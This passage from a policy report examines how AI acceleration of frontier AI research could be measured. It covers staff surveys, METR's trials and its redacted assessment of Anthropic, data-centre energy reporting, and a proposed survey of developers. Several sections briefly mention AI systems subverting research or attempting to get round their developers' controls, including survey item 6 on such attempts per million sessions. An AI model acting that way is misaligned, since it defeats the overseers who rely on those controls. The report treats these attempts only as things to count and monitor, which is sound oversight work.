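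Redwood Research cared most about the first meaning, how fast staff would have to work. It guessed, with low confidence, that they would have to work about 1.55 times as fast. If the true figure were four, the post's median forecast for AI that fully automates coding would move from about four years away to 1.3 years away.

The post also set out how it gets from researchers' speed to AI progress. It starts from Greenblatt's formula, with its exponent of 0.55 on researchers' speed, and assumes that research accounts for two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest. It considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible as alternatives to 0.55. If s is researchers' speed and a is the exponent, progress is (2/3) × s^a + 1/3 times as fast as without AI, which gives these results:

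| Exponent | Progress if staff are 1.55 times as fast | Progress if staff are 4 times as fast | Speed needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 1.2 times | 2.1 times | 3.7 times |

Anthropic's estimate implies that staff would have to be about 40 times as fast to double the pace of progress. In this formula, that requires an exponent of about 0.25, which is below the post's whole range. With an exponent of 0.7, a true fourfold gain would already have more than doubled the pace. Whether the poll result was alarming therefore depended largely on the exponent, which no staff poll can measure. Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish its model or have outsiders check it.

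Anthropic had some evidence of its own that staff overestimate a new model at first. In the early weeks, staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. When the company checked these claims, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, and that in some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. Anthropic acknowledged that it had checked only the positive claims.

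### Value and speed

Some of the confusion comes from asking people about speed when the aim is to learn about value. METR (2026) showed that, under some simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between an estimate based on people's old work and one based on their new work. Suppose a researcher used to make one chart a week by hand, which took five hours. With AI, a chart takes half an hour, and she makes ten a week. The gain in value is then between 4.5 hours a week, the time AI saves on the one chart she used to make, and 45 hours, the time it saves on all ten compared with making them by hand.

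She used to make only one chart, so a second was worth less than five hours of her time. She now makes ten, so the tenth must be worth at least half an hour. If the value of each extra chart falls steadily between those points, AI is worth about 25 hours a week to her.

The estimate based on new work is least accurate for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which nobody would have done without AI because they would have taken too long. If someone spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, that alone makes the whole week's work look 3.9 times as fast, even if the website hardly matters.

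METR's survey of technical workers asked about both speed and value, because people asked about productivity seem to think mainly about speed. Between February and April 2026, it collected usable answers from 349 people, including 71 researchers, 87 software engineers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. It asked about value in three ways, including how long it would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of the respondent, without AI, the team would need to hire.

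The median reported gain was 3x in speed and between 1.4x and 2x in value, depending on the question. Respondents estimated that their gain in value had been 1.3x a year earlier and expected it to reach 2.5x by March 2027. METR had designed two of the value questions to give matching answers, but the answers differed noticeably, so wording affected the results even within one careful survey.

METR also looked into the claims of seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Judging by the public work of two of them, it was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two others, thought one had agents doing an impressive amount of work but not producing ten times as much value, and knew too little about the last two to judge.

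The people who answered were far from a random sample. About 2 percent of those METR emailed took part, though the rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts. By the nonresponse formula, a 2 percent response rate makes the bias almost as large as the difference between those who answered and those who didn't. METR suspects that people with strong or unusual views about AI were more likely to answer.

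METR's own employees reported the lowest gains of any group. They may do different work, or be less able to shift to tasks where AI helps most. METR weakly favors a third explanation, that its staff lowered their estimates because they know about its earlier experiments, which are the main reason to distrust self-reported gains.

### What the trials found

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with sixteen experienced open-source developers. The developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2 to 39 percent. The developers believed that AI had saved them roughly a fifth of their time, an error of about 40 percentage points. METR knows of no other study that compares a survey with a field experiment for the same people and the same measure.

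The trial tested tools from early 2025, so the slowdown it found is out of date. But the size of the misjudgement still matters, because staff surveys depend on the same kind of estimate.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. This time tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the returning developers and 4 percent less for the new ones, though both margins of error include no effect. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the trial had lost some of the people and tasks that benefited most.

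Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour (the first trial had paid $150). Between 30 and 50 percent of those who took part held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One developer avoided tasks that would take AI two hours and him twenty. Holding back tasks like these can hide the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI saves nothing on five of them and 80 percent of the time on the others. If he submits only the first five, the trial will find that AI saves nothing, when it really saves 40 percent across all ten.

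There were also problems with the tasks that developers did submit. One developer finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI. Some worked on something else while an AI agent was busy, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. METR could give everyone the same tasks, which would stop developers from holding work back, but those tasks would be less like their real jobs. It could also randomise people instead of tasks, but then those who most want AI would be even less likely to join.

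Staff at a frontier developer probably depend on AI more than these volunteers did, so a trial there would face worse versions of the same problems. For now, researchers often have to choose between a flawed experiment and a survey.

### What better questions can fix

Several of the faults in these surveys would be easy to fix. A company could give its form a neutral title, let people answer with any probability, stop asking for names, and follow up with a random selection of respondents instead of only those whose answers look worrying. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, an earlier questionnaire for its staff, began by asking for the respondent's name, which discourages people from contradicting the company's view. It also asked what percentage of their work had involved AI a year before, with answers in bands of 20 percentage points, so a rise from 81 to 99 percent would not have shown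 up.

How the gain is defined matters even more. Some of the sample questions that Chan and colleagues suggest are about percentage speed-ups and hours saved, so they would tend to overstate the gain in value. Asking about both value and speed, as METR did, at least shows how much the two differ.

It's harder to decide who should answer. Anthropic moved from heavy users to a broader mix of staff. METR recommends asking managers, or researchers who study productivity, because they may be less biased about employees' gains. Redwood Research would rather survey employees who understand the definitions and have thought hard about forecasting AI than a representative sample. All three approaches are reasonable, and since nobody knows whose judgement is best, a company could survey each group separately and publish all the results. A gap between managers reporting 1.5 times and engineers reporting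 four times, for example, would be more informative than the average.

Better survey design can't give respondents information they don't have. Each researcher sees only part of the company, and an engineer who writes code faster may only add to the code waiting for someone else to review. Chan and colleagues add that staff may leave out the gain from an automated task once they no longer think of it as part of their job.

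Staff also have reasons to overstate or understate what their company's models can do. Those who own shares might like the models to look powerful, while those who want to release the next one on time might prefer that it fall short of a safety threshold. Nobody can correct for this bias without knowing which motive is stronger.

Respondents also have to compare their work with how they worked without AI, which fewer of them remember each year. A researcher who joined a frontier developer in 2026 may never have worked there without it. To make the comparison real, METR has suggested asking people how much money they would accept to give up AI tools for a month, then actually taking the tools away from some of them. When METR asked the question hypothetically in its own survey, the median answer was 29 percent of salary. A company competing with other developers would presumably want much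 more to give up the tools.

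## What outside assessors found in company records

A frontier developer's records give a more complete view of the company than any one employee has, because they include computing budgets, logs of how staff use AI, and test scores for models the public has never used. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the fullest look outsiders have had at such records.

### How METR worked

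METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to the news site Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, the computing power used for training, headcount and AI use. They also had staff surveys, a kind of evidence that METR (2026) had criticised in May. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what Anthropic supplied, which also includes the company's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work and its forecasts for a future model.

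Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR did have those models' scores, so it was probably analysing mostly numbers that Anthropic had produced.

### The change in the trend

The main public evidence is a trend in AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score, allowing for how hard each test is. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, reports that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on AECI before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since.

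| Basis | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's own earlier estimate, without its newest unreleased models | about 1.7 times |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Range across METR's alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

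"Twice as fast" means twice as many points a year on a scale whose units are arbitrary. Nobody can show that a point is as hard to gain near the top of the scale as it was lower down. The confidence interval also doesn't capture how much the choice of method matters, since at 1.1 there would be almost no acceleration.

METR offered two readings of the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's models may have trailed the best ones in 2025, in which case part of the later rise was catching up, and a trend that includes every developer gives a fairer picture. Or other companies may have tuned their earlier models to do well on these benchmarks, which would have inflated those models' scores and made progress since then look slower than it was. The two readings lead to very different conclusions about AI research automation, and the published scores are not enough to determine which is right.

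### Why METR gives AI most of the credit

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, 80 percent of the gain is 0.8, so AI alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. At the ends of METR's range, the same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.6 times.

METR credited AI with the acceleration partly because it was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. It accepted that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when progress first picked up. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the full version, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the rest of METR's reasons for crediting AI.

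In the interviews, Anthropic's researchers said that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though they saw "signs of life". If so, the acceleration comes from people working faster with AI's help.

Faster progress on an index is by itself weak evidence of automation. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared and developers turned to reinforcement learning, which trains models through trial and error. AI is very unlikely to have caused that acceleration, because Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's merged code until early 2025. A new training method could therefore have produced a second jump of the same size. METR ruled out training computing as an explanation, but this leaves open Tadepalli's explanation,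 which concerns computing for experiments.

Cotra tried a different check, working backwards from METR's result to how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work. Progress depends partly on computing power for training, which AI does not speed up, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast, the square of that speedup. Cotra raises this to about ten times because the easiest improvements are gone.

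Anthropic staff have informally reported a roughly twelvefold gain. The two figures are close, but both are shaky, and staff have overestimated such gains before. Even if the true gain were only the fourfold one staff reported in April, progress would be about 1.8 times its old pace under Redwood Research's formula, not far from METR's figure.

The data also cannot show whether the acceleration will continue. METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months, though it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the work. Globaia cites an analysis by the publication Scheme, which points out that METR's evidence fits a single jump to a faster pace as well as it fits a loop in which each gain speeds up the next. About a year of scores since October 2025 is too little to distinguish the two explanations.

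### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public. METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...".

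METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The withheld material included estimates of progress in algorithms, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Mowshowitz takes METR to be hinting that the withheld evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about it.

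A statistical agency withholds figures too, but it decides which ones, under rules that apply to every firm. Here the company under assessment decided.

Anthropic also controlled what METR could examine. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached any conclusion by then, and it never verified the division. According to Globaia, Anthropic had published its own figure in September, reporting that 6 percent of its research computing went to safety in one week of July.

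### The August report and the threshold

METR published a companion review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version described research as significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording.

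The public sentence matched the central estimate, and METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low. But Anthropic's policy sets its threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, so readers needed to know how close the estimate was to that threshold and how uncertain it was. A survey that asked whether AI had doubled the pace of progress would have recorded a truthful "no" and left out the same information.

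Anthropic's position changed within three months. In the first week of November, it warned in its investor filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met it. In its amended filing of 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met and said it was not relying on what it had observed in current models.

Anthropic's statement is therefore compatible with a pace of progress that has not yet doubled. It points in the same direction as METR's estimate but does not confirm it, and it does not establish 10 November as the date on which AI doubled Anthropic's pace.

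### An assessment compared with a survey

| | METR's assessment of Anthropic | A compulsory official survey |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Internal records and interviews | Answers to a fixed form |
| Comparability | One company, measured on its own index | The same questions for every firm |
| Repeatability | No fixed schedule or method | Regular, with occasional series breaks |
| Independence | Unpaid outsiders, but the company controls access and redactions | A government agency that controls its own publications |
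| Cost | About 27 weeks of one person's work | Minutes to a few hours for each firm |
| Legal force | None | Firms must answer |

Depth is the assessment's great advantage. No ordinary survey would have found the difference between the two versions of the August report.

Comparing developers is much harder. Each company's acceleration is measured against its own past. If one developer went from 15 to 30 index points a year and another from 10 to 20, both would report a doubling, though the first would be improving faster. A comparison would also require the developers to use the same index. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues more broadly that companies do not make standardised claims about loss-of-control risk that an outsider could verify, and that researchers have no settled methods for testing such claims.

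According to its list of updates, METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, but they cover different questions and do not form a series. The AECI estimate could be repeated for a while, though models are reaching the top of more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks.

Anthropic itself produces something closer to a regular statistic. It divides the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and rates every month how much of each Claude does. By these ratings, the share of its research work that Claude "leads" rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Claude does much of the rating. Its ratings matched those of staff exactly 59 percent of the time, while two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35 percent of the time. This is a good sign for Claude's consistency, but it also suggests that people do not share a clear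 idea of what the levels mean. An outside agency could adopt the scale but would need to settle the definitions first.

METR's independence is the most disputed point. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties could not audit the company. During the assessment, one team member held job talks with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

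METR takes donations but no fees, though companies give it access and free use of their models. This meets much of the standard in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), under which evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. The weak point is access, which METR noted it could lose in future if it criticised redactions. The direction of any bias is harder to guess. Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares, and a finding that AI is speeding up the company's research could attract investors as well as alarm regulators.

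Cost should not be an obstacle. Assuming a 40-hour week, METR's staff spent about 1,100 hours on the assessment, so five such assessments would take about 5,500 hours, plus the time of the companies' own staff. By comparison, the 117,000 firms that answered the Census Bureau's AI supplement spent about 39,000 hours on it, at about 20 minutes each. Finding qualified people whom both the companies and the public would trust is probably a bigger problem than paying them.

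The assessment had no legal force, so METR could not compel an answer or reverse the decision to drop the check on computing. Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

### What one company's consent made visible

Anthropic's consent added less to the public numbers than the assessment's length might suggest. The company had already published the estimate of about 1.7 times in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz explains that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate, but he thinks that argument fails once the unreleased models are included.

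The public also learned that Anthropic's private estimate was less certain than its public one, and heard the judgement of people who had seen the unpublished evidence. It learned nothing comparable about any other developer. METR's published work with OpenAI this autumn tested how well the company monitors its AI agents, not how fast its research is moving.

Even METR's all-developer estimate of 1.4 presumably used only released models from Anthropic's rivals. If those companies also have much stronger private models, the estimate is too low, and only their records could show by how much.

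## Compulsory reports from small groups of firms

METR could examine Anthropic's records only because Anthropic agreed, but a government can order a company to answer questions. The American government has done this to AI developers once, on 26 January 2024, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as building, or planning to build, the most powerful AI models.

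### The Commerce Department's survey

The survey carried out President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which told the Commerce Secretary to make these companies report. In September 2024 BIS proposed to follow the single survey with regular reports. Under the proposal in the Federal Register (2024), a company would have to report if it was training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or planned to within six months. It would also have to report if it owned or was acquiring a networked cluster that could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster running at 10²⁰ operations a second would reach the training threshold in about eleven and a half days. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

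Each company would have emailed BIS every quarter about any such activities. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to finish an incomplete answer and 7 days to clarify an unclear one. A company that stopped training large models would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters. BIS expected the work to take 5,000 hours a year. If all 15 companies had to report, that would be about 330 hours each, compared with about two and a half hours for the government's business research survey.

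The questions had to cover training plans and the security around them, who held each model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Research automation was not on the list, so BIS did not have to ask about it. BIS could still have done so, because the list was a minimum and ended with a general heading for safety and national security risks.

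The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand reports, inspect a company's books and take sworn testimony for purposes that include studying whether American industry can support national defence. BIS had long used the act to survey industries about their finances, supply chains and research. For AI, BIS argued that arms manufacturers would build these models into their products, so the government needed to know which models existed and whether they were safe and reliable.

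The act prohibits officials from publishing a company's answers unless the president decides that keeping them secret would harm national defence. The proposal did not provide for any published statistics either. Rivals would therefore not have seen the answers, but officials could have used them, and BIS wanted them partly to decide whether the government should intervene.

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* calls it "now-repealed". The rulemaking record still lists the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) rule as proposed, and there is no sign of a final version.

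The revocation removed the instruction to survey AI developers, but BIS still has the power to do so under the act and a separate 2012 order. A president could therefore restart the survey without a new AI law, as long as Congress continues to renew the act every few years.

### Data centres and their electricity

The companies that run data centres are also secretive, and until recently no American source comprehensively measured their sites' energy use. The U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, began trying to measure it in March 2026. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies with data centres in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, and asked each to report on the electricity use, energy sources, servers and cooling of at least one site.

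These pilot surveys were voluntary. In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) explained that the type of federal approval it was using did not allow it to require responses, and that the results would not be official statistics. The agency wanted to learn which questions produced good data before it designed a compulsory national survey, and it planned a second round of pilots in at least three more states.

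EIA proposed the national survey on 27 November. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the survey would cover every data centre designed for at least one megawatt of computing equipment, or about 1,400 respondents a year. Each return would take about 8.7 hours to complete. The notice did not specify whether answering would be compulsory. EIA would publish only totals, under CIPSEA, the federal law on statistical confidentiality.

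That law conflicts with what some supporters want from the survey. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) called the information necessary to hold data-centre companies accountable, including for their promises to pay a fair share of utility costs. EIA could show that data centres as a group were using far more power than expected, but it could not tell a utility regulator that a particular operator had broken its promise.

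Regulators can get identifiable figures from the electricity companies instead. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a US federal decision that requires utilities to list customers using at least 50 megawatts in a register of large loads. It also reports that Congress passed a bill on 1 December requiring EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, which utilities file annually. A utility meters and bills its customers, so it knows how much electricity a data centre uses and has less reason than the data centre to understate it. There is no similar outside source for AI research automation, because nobody outside a frontier developer measures how much of its research AI does.

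### The European scheme

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) already requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report every year on their energy, water, waste heat, renewable power, computing capacity and data traffic. The Commission can see every return, and each national government can see those from its own territory. The public sees only totals and averages for each country and for the whole European Union.

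The Commission may publish an average for one type or size of data centre only if the category includes at least three data centres. This offers less protection than a statistical agency's usual rule, because it counts data centres rather than companies. Three Google data centres would meet the minimum, and the published average would be Google's. The rule also does not apply to national totals. If only one data centre in a small country reported, the country's energy total would be that site's consumption, although the Commission's general duty of confidentiality should stop it from publishing the figure.

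According to Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, proposed identical wording for the confidentiality clause in early 2024. Their text classed all information about individual data centres as commercially confidential, which would also prevent the public from obtaining it through freedom of information requests. The Commission added the clause almost word for word, though it maintains that confidentiality was always part of its plan. Ten legal scholars told the journalists that the clause could breach European transparency rules, some citing an international treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information.

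People close to the Commission said the reason for the secrecy was that operators might stop reporting if each site's figures became public. But by April 2026 only 36 percent of eligible data centres, about 770, had reported, and the Commission judged only 80 percent of the data to be reliable. That leaves usable data for roughly 29 percent of the sites the rules cover.

The response rate might have been even lower without the confidentiality clause, and the scheme was less than two years old. Still, a legal duty and a promise of secrecy together did little better than a survey in Texas. Martinez (2026) reports in *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use* that fewer than a third of the companies Texas asked about water and electricity replied. Officials heard from 28 companies with 92 facilities, and one legislator called the result "Bad data, bad study." The compulsory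 Annual Business Survey, which sends repeated reminders, gets answers from about 63 percent of firms. Persistent follow-up probably matters at least as much as a promise of secrecy, though the surveys differ in too many ways to be sure.

The European promise of confidentiality has also become weaker. Joyner and Schmidt (2026), in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*, report that 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission in May to remove the confidentiality clause. In September the Commission proposed a rating scheme, and the first labels for individual data centres are expected in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). Most of what operators report will stay confidential, but the European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards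 for data centres* (2026) also announced a consultation on minimum performance standards. An operator that reported poor efficiency in 2025, expecting only officials to see the figure, may soon have to display a poor rating. It may later have to meet a standard that the Commission set partly by using that operator's data.

Neither energy survey would reveal much about AI research automation. The respondent is the company that runs the building, so a developer that rents its computers might not appear. The figures also combine the electricity used for training, experiments and serving customers.

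### The oil companies in the 1970s

EIA has collected data from a much smaller and more powerful group of firms. After the oil price shocks of the 1970s, many Americans suspected the major oil companies of profiteering. The companies' public accounts did little to settle the matter, because each company combined the results of its oil wells, refineries, chemical plants and foreign operations differently. In the 1977 law that created the Department of Energy, Congress required EIA to collect standardised financial reports from major energy companies.

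For about three decades, two or three dozen companies filled in EIA's form every year. They used common definitions to break down their revenue, costs and investment by line of business, and between the United States and other countries. EIA published combined figures for the group and for the companies' activities, and kept the individual returns confidential.

Oil companies had to report separate figures for their different activities. A similar form would deal with the problem Alphabet poses for surveys of AI, because it would make the company separate Google DeepMind's costs from those of its advertising business. But publication was easier with two dozen contributors than it would be with five, and the oil companies were reporting money, which their accountants already tracked, rather than a speed-up.

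### What the AI safety laws require

By late 2026, California, New York and the European Union had laws requiring frontier developers to report on safety. California's is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). New York's RAISE Act is similar, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law. In the EU, the duties come from the AI Act, and a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets out one way to meet them. Meta declined to sign the code, but the AI Act still applies to it.

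| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers training above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Much the same group | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
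| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
| What the public sees | Companies' safety policies and model reports, and a yearly anonymised summary of incidents from 2027 | Companies' safety policies and a yearly report from the new office | Summaries of companies' safety documents, where needed to manage the risks |

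None of the three requires a developer to report how much of its research AI does or how much this speeds the research up. California comes closest in what it collects. A large developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. A company that lets AI agents run its experiments might well discuss this in the summary. But the summary has to cover only the assessments the company has made, and the company largely decides what to assess, so if it never studies how AI affects its pace of research, it has nothing to report about that.

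The European code's wording comes closest. It lists the ability to automate AI research and development among the model capabilities that developers should consider when looking for risks, so a developer that follows the code should tell the AI Office what it has found about this ability. That information describes what the model can do, and is of limited use for working out what work the company has handed over to it. Two developers with equally capable models could write similar reports even if one used its model for most experiments and the other for very few.

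Incident reports are even less relevant. They cover harm, stolen models and loss of control, so a company whose research doubled in speed without such an incident would have nothing to report. Anthropic's November filing for investors is still the clearest official record of research acceleration.

### Reports that officials can act on

Officials may use the same number differently depending on whether it appears in a safety report or a statistical return. The California attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a developer that breaks the state's reporting rules, but a Census Bureau official who learned of the same conduct from a survey could not pass that information on.

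If its report could prompt action, a company has a reason to choose its words and methods carefully. Suppose a law required stricter safeguards once AI had doubled a developer's pace of progress, and three defensible ways of estimating the effect gave multiples of 1.7, 1.9 and 2.4. The developer would be tempted to report 1.9 and explain the method in detail, and this could not fairly be called lying. California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances, as the 1.9 probably would be.

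With legal immunity for its statistical return, the same company would have no regulatory reason to avoid reporting 2.4. It would also have little reason to spend much time on the answer, because no one would hold it accountable for a careless one. A busy manager might write down last quarter's estimate.

The difference matters more for incidents. A developer that monitors its AI agents closely will discover more attempts to get round its controls than one that hardly looks. If developers have to report every discovery to an official who can investigate, the one that monitors closely runs a greater risk of investigation. A confidential statistical count would remove most of that disadvantage, and it could show regulators how common such attempts are across the industry, though not which companies they happen at.

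The Commerce Department's approach falls between the two. It promised to keep companies' answers secret from the public and competitors, but left officials free to act on them. This would reassure a developer worried mainly about its rivals, but do little for one worried mainly about the government. Frontier developers probably fear both, though outsiders don't know how much they fear each. No government appears to have asked the same companies the same question about AI under both arrangements, so there is no direct measure of how much each affects candour.

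The energy surveys suggest that when there are thousands of respondents, officials should worry first about missing answers. Five developers are easy to chase, so slanted answers are the greater concern. The power to inspect records helps officials detect them. Under the Defense Production Act, officials could have asked the developer in the example for its internal estimates and found the 2.4.

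## Designing an official survey of frontier developers

Several organisations want governments to collect figures on AI research automation. They disagree about whether companies should have to answer and who should see the answers.

### Existing proposals

METR made the earliest proposal in March 2025, while the White House was gathering ideas for its AI Action Plan. Its *Response to Request for Information* (2025) recommended measuring automation at the leading American developers and suggested, as one starting point, the ratio of their research spending on computing to their spending on staff. METR also wanted the statistical agencies to make frequent measurement of research automation a top priority, through new surveys or extra questions in existing ones. The final plan instead asked the agencies to study AI's effects on jobs.

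Chan and colleagues picked four of their fourteen measures for confidential reporting to governments: AI's part in high-stakes decisions, incidents of AI systems subverting research, the division of computing power, and the capital share. They rate all of these except the capital share among the most sensitive measures.

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes persuading developers to publish figures such as how much computing goes to experiments designed by AI, how often people review AI's work, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. It recommends against a legal duty to publish these figures, and would reserve such duties for information about how companies manage risks. But it also reports that companies now disclose most of this information only partially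 or not at all, and under a voluntary scheme a developer with something to hide could keep withholding it.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, work out how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. Developers would share their measurements with CAISI, and outside assessors certified by CAISI would check them periodically.

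Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, makes eleven recommendations for better official statistics on AI. None would measure automation inside a developer. The closest are agreements for AI companies to share data with statistical agencies and a standard method for the usage figures those companies publish. Both would use developers as a source of information about their customers.

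*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), contains the most detailed plan. Each developer would file a confidential report on its research automation every quarter, and another within four business days of any major change. ARI modelled these filings on listed companies' reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission. They would rest mainly on figures an auditor could check, such as the share of computing used by AI systems working autonomously, supplemented by the company's own estimates. The government would publish a yearly report on the industry as a whole. ARI was still promoting a disclosure framework in October, when DiMolfetta (2026) reported on it in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*.

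ARI's filings would go to a regulator. ARI promises developers no penalty for a truthful disclosure alone, but a filing could lead to an inspection. The inspection's findings could tighten the company's reporting duties or count against it in a review of its safety practices, so its lawyers would still read every filing closely.

### An illustrative survey

A statistical survey would promise companies that nobody could use their answers against them. The survey described here is an illustration, and no government or organisation has proposed it in this form.

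**Which companies qualify.** In the illustration, a company would have to answer if it had ever trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had spent at least $1 billion on AI research in the past year. The spending test would keep the group small as computing gets cheaper. A company that fell below it would stay in the survey for two more years, so that one year of low spending would not change the group. ARI uses the same training threshold but requires only $100 million of yearly spending on training. The July version of a bill, the FRONTIER Act, would reserve its strictest duties for developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

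The answers would cover AI research worldwide, including Google DeepMind's work in London, but leave out the rest of a conglomerate such as Alphabet.

**Who answers what.** No single person at a developer could answer every question well, so three groups would fill in separate forms.

| Form | Item |
|---|---|
| Finance department, every quarter | 1. Total research spending, and the part that went on staff |
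| | 2. Spending on computing for research |
| Engineers, from system records, every quarter | 3. Chip-hours for training models, running experiments, AI systems that help research staff, and serving customers |
| | 4. Share of experiment chip-hours in experiments that AI launched without a person's approval |
| | 5. Share of new research code that a person read before the company adopted it |
| | 6. Attempts by AI systems to get around controls, per million monitored sessions |
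| | 7. Computing needed to train a model to a fixed test score |
| Random sample of research staff, twice a year | 8. Value of their work compared with working without AI |
| | 9. Share of their time spent checking AI's work |
| | 10. AI's part in the last major decision they helped to make |

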